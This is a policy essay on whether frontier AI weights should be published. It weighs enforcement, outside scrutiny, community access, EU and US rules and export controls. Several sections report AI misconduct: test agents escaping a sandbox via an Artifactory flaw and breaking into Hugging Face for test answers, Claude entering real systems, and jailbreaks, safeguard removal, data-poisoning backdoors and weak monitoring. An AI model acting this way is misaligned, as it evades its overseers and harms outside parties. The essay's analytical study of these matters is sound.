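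Each side would benefit from its own proposals. Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which signed the letter, sell chips to anyone who runs a model. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, Hugging Face and Together AI host models, and many of the smaller signatories build products that would cost more if they relied on closed models. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they keep their strongest models closed. Some signatories, such as EleutherAI and Open Athena, are non-profits whose work depends on openness.

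Anthropic, which is not among the signatories, earns its money by selling access to closed models, and cheap open-weight models compete with them. Amodei denies that he is trying to protect the business, and his opposition to a ban that would have helped Anthropic makes his denial more credible. But he also supports stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against distillation, both of which would slow some of Anthropic's main competitors. AISI and CAISI do not sell models, so their measurements are a better basis for judging a release than either side's assurances.

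## What concentrated control means for the safety argument

Communities cannot govern the largest open-weight models by themselves, because they lack what they need to rebuild them. This is a reason to keep the weights closed only if the companies that would hold them, and the governments that can give those companies orders, would govern the models better. Communities gain nothing by entrusting the models to companies whose work nobody inspects.

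A closed developer has one advantage, which is that it can withdraw its model. A few companies hold most of the data, GPUs and skill, and this affects the rest of the comparison: how easily a government can enforce a rule on release, how much outsiders can find and fix, what communities would lose, what developers can do before release, and who can hold them to account.

### Enforcing a rule on release

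Few organisations can afford to pre-train a frontier model, and those that can need so many processors that their suppliers know who they are. A government that wanted tests before release could therefore name the developers and send inspectors to each. A ban on hacking tools, by comparison, is very hard to enforce because a single programmer can write one at home. Business use of AI is concentrated too. Three providers account for about 88% of American enterprises' use of AI models through paid connections, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection.

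However, no single government can regulate all the developers. An American ban on releasing model weights would apply to Meta and Nvidia but not to their Chinese competitors, so people who wanted to run their own model would have more reason to choose a Chinese one. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls on the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Such models might attract hospitals and companies, which benefit from good safeguards, but they would do little to stop criminals, who can choose whichever model helps them most.

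The American government has some influence over Chinese developers through the chips they rent, which it began to license in November 2026. But a shortage of chips slows harmless releases along with dangerous ones.

A rule aimed at the few companies that pre-train frontier models would also miss groups that make a published model more dangerous. Through post-training alone, Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score at turning flaws into attacks. Other well-funded organisations could try the same with downloaded weights, and antirez, who created the database Redis, expects some of them to do so. antirez adds that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could leak it. Leaked weights would be as impossible to recall as published ones, and the leak might come before the company had finished testing the model.

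### What "many eyes" can do for a model

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1999), the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that when many people can read a program, somebody will soon understand any fault in it. The companies that signed the July 2026 open letter apply the same reasoning to open weights, in a passage that Willison quotes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

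Even in software, after someone finds a flaw, developers still have to repair it and users have to install the repair. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption software OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords from web servers. Anyone could read the code, but the flaw had gone unnoticed for two years. The maintainers published a repair the day they announced the flaw, but many servers ran the old version for months.

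Open weights help outsiders find flaws by letting them run a model as often as they like and look inside it without permission. But some flaws are easy to find without the weights. The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and nerve agents by interfering with the standing instructions that frame each conversation, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Someone could try a similar attack on a closed model. Other flaws, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model write insecure code, are hard to trace without the training data.

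Repair is harder because outsiders can usually only fine-tune the model, so a thorough repair depends on the developer. Mindgard told Moonshot what it had found but had not heard back when CBS News reported the story. Mazin Gilbert, who heads the Agentic AI Foundation, argues that people can fix the flaws in open models because everyone can see them. But he adds in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that the businesses using these systems have to invest in the maintainers.

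The comparison with software fails most clearly over whether users will install a repair. A hospital installs a security update because the flaw could harm the hospital. If the flaw is that a model will help build a bomb, the person who wants the bomb would have to install the repair. Some users instead remove the safeguards a model already has, and a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a term for such models, finds more than 8,000. Having many people inspect a model can therefore protect those who run it from flaws that would hurt them, such as a planted weakness or, for a hospital, a bias against some patients. It does much less to protect everyone else from a user who wants to keep the flaw.

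The developer of a closed model can repair it for every user at once, but fewer people are looking for faults. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary on the company's report. Outsiders could not inspect the filter or its logs, so they had little chance of finding the gap first.

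Some safety research needs only a connection to a model, while other research needs the weights or more.

| Safety research | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Testing whether clever requests get round the safeguards | A connection to the model |
| Studying the model's internal workings | The weights |
| Testing whether fine-tuning removes the safeguards | The weights, or a service that lets customers fine-tune |
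| Repeating an experiment on the same model years later | The weights, or a developer that keeps the old version running |
| Tracing a flaw to its source | The weights, training data and checkpoints |
| Testing whether filtered data prevents a dangerous skill | Training data and the computing power to train models |
| Measuring how people misuse models in practice | Records from the companies that host them |

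A supporter of restriction can answer that much of the research on weights works with smaller or older open models, and that companies could let approved researchers study the newest ones. But results from small models may not carry over to much larger ones, and companies could exclude their critics when choosing whom to approve.

Restriction could also weaken research into safeguards that survive fine-tuning. A recent preprint found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). Companies that keep their weights private have less reason to pay for this work, since their customers don't have the weights and so can't tamper with them.

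### What communities would lose

People have built more than 150,000 models on Qwen alone, so a general ban on publishing weights would cut off the supply of most models that communities build on. They could keep their existing copies, but these would fall further behind newer models each year. Few developers have enough data and GPUs to train large models, which makes a ban enforceable but also leaves communities dependent on the companies' releases. If communities could easily train large models themselves, they would lose little from a ban, but a government would have many more developers to regulate.

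Some companies would lose a lot of money. The European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews. A bank can go back to paying more, but volunteers who maintain free software often cannot. antirez argues that those outside a closed company's security programme are already missing flaws they could otherwise find. Attackers who can afford to train an open-weight model further have an advantage over these maintainers.

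A narrow rule would avoid most of these losses, because most of the models people download are small. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests would exempt less capable models, which would spare the town council's housing assistant. Communities can also lose access without any rule, as they did when Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed.

But a narrow rule may broaden over time, because abilities that only the largest models have today will probably appear in much cheaper ones within a few years. A limit based on general ability would gradually cover ordinary models. A limit based on specific dangers, such as help with making a virus more infectious, would be less likely to do so, though testers would have to keep measuring those dangers.

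### Making a model safer before release

A community cannot reliably remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but the developer can keep it out of the training data. Besides publishing or withholding a dangerous model, its developer could therefore train and publish a new one without that knowledge.

antirez thinks a model trained without certain branches of science would still be useful for many other things. A user could not easily make up the gap by supplying documents, antirez argues, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The biology study by O'Brien and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since their filtered models did answer questions about passages the researchers supplied. Planning an experiment is much harder than answering a question about a passage, however, and nobody has shown that documents alone would get a filtered model that far.

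Hacking is the main difficulty, as Moonshot's limited success with Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. Filtering also denies knowledge to people with good reasons to use it. In a reply to a critic, which Zvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's filters against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them. A closed developer can relax such a filter for a laboratory it has checked, but a laboratory that downloads a model with no knowledge of viruses has to teach it the subject.

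Developers can also prevent harm by giving defenders a head start. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had the first models of its Mythos class in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, so that the partners could work on their defences. His claim that many companies secured their systems in those months comes from Anthropic itself, but defenders can repair far more in four months than in the two weeks Z.ai gave them with GLM-5.3. Anthropic also chose who got the head start, and a hospital outside the programme had no way to appeal.

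### The break-in at Hugging Face

Restricting release leaves decisions about the strongest models to a few companies and the governments with power over them. These companies and governments are accountable if others can find out what they did, demand reasons and impose consequences. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a hard test of that accountability because a closed developer caused the harm.

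OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access, only access to an internal store of software packages called Artifactory. They found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, used it to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them. According to a later OpenAI technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

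OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. They traced it to the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. They shut it down, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again the next day.

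The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity three days later, on 19 July. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and made the incident public on 21 July. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but according to The Record, a security news site, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

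Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So it analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, run on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the work took hours instead of days, and the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions, but this would have been more useful a week earlier. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have an open-weight model ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

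Keeping the weights closed did not prevent this harm, because OpenAI itself was running the models. According to its technical report, the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, a closed developer's controls can work well, but in July nobody outside OpenAI could make it keep them on. OpenAI then published a detailed account and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. If criminals had run the same attack with a downloaded model, Hugging Face might never have learned who was responsible.

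In July, Anthropic searched its own records of hacking tests, about 141,000 transcripts, for similar cases and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A further search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Nobody could do such a search for an open-weight model, because nobody holds all the records. But Anthropic still took about seven months to find the January incident, and found it while preparing for outside scrutiny.

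### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

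The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the method had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but outsiders had little other information because the government had not set out its evidence.

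In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Fable was returning worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes how the suspension frustrated security companies that used the models to find and fix flaws.

The episode shows that a closed model can be stopped quickly, which is the main safety advantage of withholding the weights. It also shows that a government can use this power without publishing its reasons or following a set procedure. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. No public evidence connects the June order to that dispute, but a company that has refused a government's request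 has reason to fear such an order, whatever the motive. After the June order, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new models before release and to assign staff to work on the government's priorities, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues instead that open models can keep a government from interfering with people's access to information and services. But once people have downloaded a model, a justified government order is just as hard to enforce as an unjustified one.

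### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards. They thought the company's evidence was far from adequate to rule out hidden aims. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

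This check was useful because the public learned something unwelcome that only people with inside information could know. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers have only METR's word for this, and they cannot know whether Anthropic would have treated a harsher verdict the same way.

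METR had far more access for its second review, published in November, of the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted much of METR's related work on how fast the company is developing AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, but said the details could help competitors go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge some of the most important evidence.

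Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, close social ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges the ties and shares a building with some employees of AI companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed this, while another thought six people could not audit such a company. Gyges is right that METR cannot compel Anthropic to do anything, but it can inform lawmakers, customers and investors who can. It has also published doubts, so its close ties have not kept it quiet.

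Employees are another source of information. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". The public heard this only after he had left.

### What closed providers can detect and stop

Closed companies do much better at catching customers who misuse their models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News.

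Anthropic also keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Before releasing Fable, the company and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. None found a method that worked universally, though Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. It aims to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to detect successful ones quickly enough to shut them down.

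These controls have gaps, such as the eleven-month failure of the misuse filter. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic admits in the filing for its planned stock-market listing that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour by the models themselves. Still, a would-be poisoner runs some risk of losing their account and being contacted by the police when using Claude, but not when using a downloaded model.

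Companies that keep control of their models therefore govern their customers' conduct better than any community could, but the evidence that they govern their own conduct well is much weaker. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory, and Anthropic overlooked a break-in for months.

### Concentrated power as a safety risk

Most arguments for restriction are about the harm that strangers might do with a model, and rest on the assumption that the people who keep it will use it well. Konwinski rejects that assumption. He writes that a few private companies already decide who can work on the strongest models and which kinds of research to allow. He thinks most of their leaders are thoughtful, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". antirez makes a similar point, that nobody chose the chief executives of AI companies to make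 decisions for humanity.

Suppose one company, or a government that controls it, had exclusive use of a model that outperformed everyone else's at research, persuasion and hacking. It could use the model to weaken its competitors, spy on its critics or influence elections, and then use what it gained to build a still better model. Its opponents would have only weaker tools to resist with. This power might be as hard to take back as published weights, which are dangerous because nobody can recall them. A safety assessment would then have to weigh the chance of this against the chance of an epidemic or a large cyberattack.

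In an essay from about 2024, Chatham House already described central control of AI as a systemic risk that openness could reduce, and warned that requiring developers to have licences could leave only the largest in business. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a great concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*. The companies asking for safety rules also stand to gain from them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe thinks many of their concerns are genuine, but notes in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that cheaper competitors threaten their position.

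The best reply is that the leading company keeps the power that matters most even when weights are published, because it still trains the next model and can run far more copies of it than anyone else. An authoritarian government can also download published weights, and it has far more machines to run them on than its critics do. On this view, competition law, outside inspection and public computing power are better remedies. Konwinski partly agrees, since he does not favour openness at all costs and wants a large research commons where scientists could work on frontier models without joining a private company.

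This reply is strong, but it omits that open-weight models limit how far ahead the leading companies can get. As long as somebody publishes a comparable model within four to seven months, a company that abuses its lead has to do so quickly, and its victims will soon have similar tools. A customer who can switch to a downloaded model is also harder to threaten. These are real checks on power, though they give nobody a vote on how a company trains its models.

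The limit may be weakening. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat. At that pace, a four-month lead represents about as much progress as an eight-month lead did a year earlier. If AI continues to speed up AI research, the leading companies could pull further ahead in ability even if their lead in months stays the same.

### Which links favour restriction

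Enforcement is a reason to favour restriction if the United States and China apply similar rules. If only one does, the rule will mainly change which country's models people download.

Communities depend on companies to release models, which is a reason against restriction, and a stronger one the more models a rule covers. The record on accountability is also a reason against leaving the strongest models to companies and governments as they now operate, although closed companies' ability to catch dangerous customers is a substantial reason for it. Better oversight could weaken the accountability objection without changing who holds the weights.

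Whether outside scrutiny matters more than preventing misuse depends on what the model can do. If a model's worst likely use is writing fraudulent emails that a dozen other models could write, outside research on its weights is worth more than the small added risk. If a model could guide a beginner through making a virus more infectious, the harm from one misuse could outweigh all the benefits of open research, and selected researchers could study the model without the weights being public. But if the developer had kept that knowledge out of the training data, and independent testers had tried and failed to restore it by fine-tuning, biological risk would be little reason to withhold the weights. Developers cannot yet separate hacking skill from programming skill in this way. For a model that hacks much better than anything people can already download, the most defensible course is to delay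 releasing the weights until defenders outside the company's own circle have had time to use the model.

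## Rules and institutions that would change who decides

If a dangerous model should stay closed until outside defenders have had time to use it, someone needs the authority to make its developer wait and to choose the defenders. At present the developer usually decides whether to wait and who the defenders are. The many proposals for changing this differ in which resource they move (weights, data, computing power or knowledge) and who gains the power to decide. A government that buys GPUs for universities moves computing power to them, but if a ministry has to approve every training run, the ministry gains the power to decide.

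### The European Union's AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

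The exemption covers fewer models than people usually call "open source". To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if some commercial users need separate permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires large hosting companies to get such permission, so the model probably falls outside the exemption.

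Models with what the Act calls systemic risk get no exemption. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations, which would cost about $14 million at the prices used for the $4 million example. The largest K2-Horizon model took about a fifth as many operations. Above the threshold, developers of open and closed models alike must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A count of operations is a crude measure of danger, since post-training like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3 might add very little to it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but only if it notices the danger.

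These duties mostly don't apply to communities that adapt models. Under the guidelines, they count as developers of a new model only if their changes take more than about a third of the computation used for the original. AI Singapore, for instance, further trained a Meta model on a little over 1% as many tokens as Meta had used.

The training-data summary is the part of the Act that informs the public. Under the Commission's template, developers must name the largest public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied the most text, in general the top 10% by volume. If a developer had taken the novelist's book from a large public dataset, the novelist could find the dataset's name in the summary and look for her book there. A small forum for people with a rare illness would probably not reach the top 10%, so its members would not learn from the summary whether their posts were used.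 The Open Source Initiative's definition requires much more, namely the provenance of all the data. The summary also doesn't give anyone a right to have a text removed.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Once weights are published, such an order could only stop the developer from distributing more copies, and a company with few European customers might ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels research centre, argues that current rules are not equipped for the risks of advanced open-weight models.

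### American testing plans

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on developers' cooperation and expressly creates no mandatory licence for releasing a model. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

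News reports such as *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) place the 30 days before public release. The order places them before release to the trusted partners, so officials would see a model earlier than the reports suggest.

The order also tells agencies to help defenders whom AI companies might overlook, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes distributed. If this works, a small hospital could get help without applying to OpenAI or Anthropic. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it works. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

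Three unnamed people quoted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) say the framework will not apply to open-weight models. This exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a test before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall afterwards. The NSA's threshold already excludes less capable models, so the exemption makes a difference only for open-weight models capable enough to need review. This weakens the defence that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. An article in Tech Policy Press sensibly argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else.

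Chinese developers would probably not volunteer their models for American review in any case. The US government can still test Chinese weights once they are public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But CAISI, whose new name refers to "super intelligence", has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A hospital deciding whether to install a Chinese model has therefore lost a useful independent source of information.

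The administration has threatened Chinese developers more than it has restricted them. In July 2026 it was reportedly reviving plans for a ban on Chinese models, though Uko (2026) notes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. By November, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Its customers would learn which company trained the model, but not what data it was trained on.

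### Bills in Congress

The proposed Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department find out what keeps people from using American open models and develop policies to promote them. The department would also assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" for censorship, data security and help with weapons, and publish comparisons with American ones. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the bill on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). It passed a House subcommittee five days later, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). A vote in the full committee comes next, and the bill will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress meets in January.

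The published comparisons could fill some of the gap CAISI has left. But no provision in Evans's summary would give communities data or computing power, or require American companies to publish anything. The bill defines a qualifying open model mainly by its developer's nationality, while people who want to rebuild a model care more about whether they can get the training data.

Two other bills would require more of developers. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would make companies that train the most capable models publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. These duties depend on what a model can do, so they could in principle apply to both open and closed models. The U.S. Congress' draft *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would give federal regulators a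 year to set disclosure requirements.

The larger package that includes the FRONTIER Act could also reduce what the public knows. According to the office of Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, the package would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, the nearest American equivalent of the European summary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her fellow Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so the version that eventually gets a vote may be stricter.

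### China's undecided balance

The Chinese government has more influence over the supply of open-weight models than the EU or the US government, because most of the strongest ones come from companies it can command. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights, pointing out that Xi's next theme was keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese regulation of generative AI also gives development and security equal emphasis.

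Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Open release has served it well so far by putting Chinese technology into use around the world, attracting investment to start-ups and undercutting expensive American services. It also suits companies that lack the chips to serve all their users themselves. The government could stop a release through legal or other means, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

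Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for Beijing to restrict open models than dissidents using them to evade censorship, which is the reason people often expect. Webster considers restrictions over censorship unlikely because going online in China involves several identity checks and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. If cyberattacks are the more likely trigger, the improvement in hacking between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro matters to Beijing too, and one serious attack with a Chinese model could end open releases within months.

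### Why export controls reach chips better than weights

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before supplying something to a foreign buyer. It works best when few companies make the product, the seller knows who the buyer is, and the buyer has to keep coming back. Advanced chips fit this description, and so does a hosted AI service, since every request passes through the company's servers. Anthropic could therefore obey the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at once by switching both models off, even though it could not check each user's nationality in time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

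Publishing a model's weights involves no sale that a government could license, and anyone who has downloaded them needs nothing more from the developer. American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that extended export controls to the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the whole rule.

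A government could instead forbid developers to publish model weights without a licence. According to an article in Just Security, developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access. Such a rule would also do little about misuse inside the United States or about models released in China.

Controls on computing power affect future models instead. The November rule on rented computing power covers certain data centres abroad that serve companies headquartered in China. Some operators already serving these companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the rule would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind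 flagship models, whereas measures against distillation would sooner affect post-training and the smaller updates between flagships.

The effect will differ between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do, according to Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips, and Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether those chips can sustain long training runs. The Business Times reports that Moonshot has been trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. One of the newspaper's sources expects Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, around mid-2027.

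American policy on chips has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 to Alibaba, but none had shipped. Members of Congress want to add stricter rules to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them remotely to Chinese companies. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues instead that governments should abandon export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs. The argument is persuasive for published weights. The delays expected at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest that chip controls can slow a developer, but the controls take computing power from Chinese companies without giving any to communities.

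Rules could also apply to the companies that host models. American officials have discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. A narrower duty to look for misuse and ban dangerous customers would keep those models available and apply to models from any country. It would miss anyone who runs a model privately, and it would give hosts another reason to read their customers' requests.

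### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

Antitrust law limits how far competitors may cooperate, and leading AI companies have asked Congress for protection from it so they can work together against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that companies using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

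The institute argues that American companies now publish weights only occasionally, so nobody can plan around the next release. A schedule would make planning possible, because a company that broke it could lose legal protection. People who build on a model would have an enforceable promise, which Qwen's users lacked when Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed.

The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so good that they gave away the company's main product. The institute believes such models exist but admits that the range is narrow. If the best Chinese open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, an American release would have to match what the leading companies were selling less than seven months earlier, and those companies might still be earning money from models of that age. A three-month evaluation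 would use up much of the time in which the release was useful.

A weakness of the plan is that it shares only weights, so Americans who downloaded them from OpenAI or Anthropic could not verify how the models were trained. The institute warns of the same problem with Chinese models, and notes that as few as 250 poisoned documents can plant a hidden flaw. It also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet. Congress could improve the plan by also requiring provenance records.

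Antitrust protection could also harm everyone else, because companies allowed to discuss distillation together could start agreeing on prices, or on terms that keep smaller competitors out. This would increase the concentration of power that open releases are supposed to reduce. Much would also depend on who chose the evaluators, because evaluators could hold up a release. If the companies chose them, the companies could use them to delay a release they did not want to make.

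### Staged release and vetted access

Staged release means making a model available to more people step by step, with time between steps to look for problems. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. Between February and November, it published the weights of four versions, ranging from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion, and watched for misuse between releases. It could not take back a version it had published, but it could have stopped before releasing the next. Developers now more often offer a model only through a service at first and publish its weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

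Releasing a model in stages mostly affects when people get the weights. It changes who decides only if someone other than the developer can stop the next stage. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests would give someone else that power, while the American framework leaves it with the developer.

Vetted access lets approved researchers study a model that stays closed to the public. Existing arrangements are limited. Tan and colleagues note that companies sometimes give outside evaluators access to a model and credits worth $1,000 or more, which the code of practice under the EU's AI Act encourages. But the company may monitor the researchers' work and can end their access. Researchers often cannot tell whether they are testing the version the public uses, or whether it behaves differently under evaluation.

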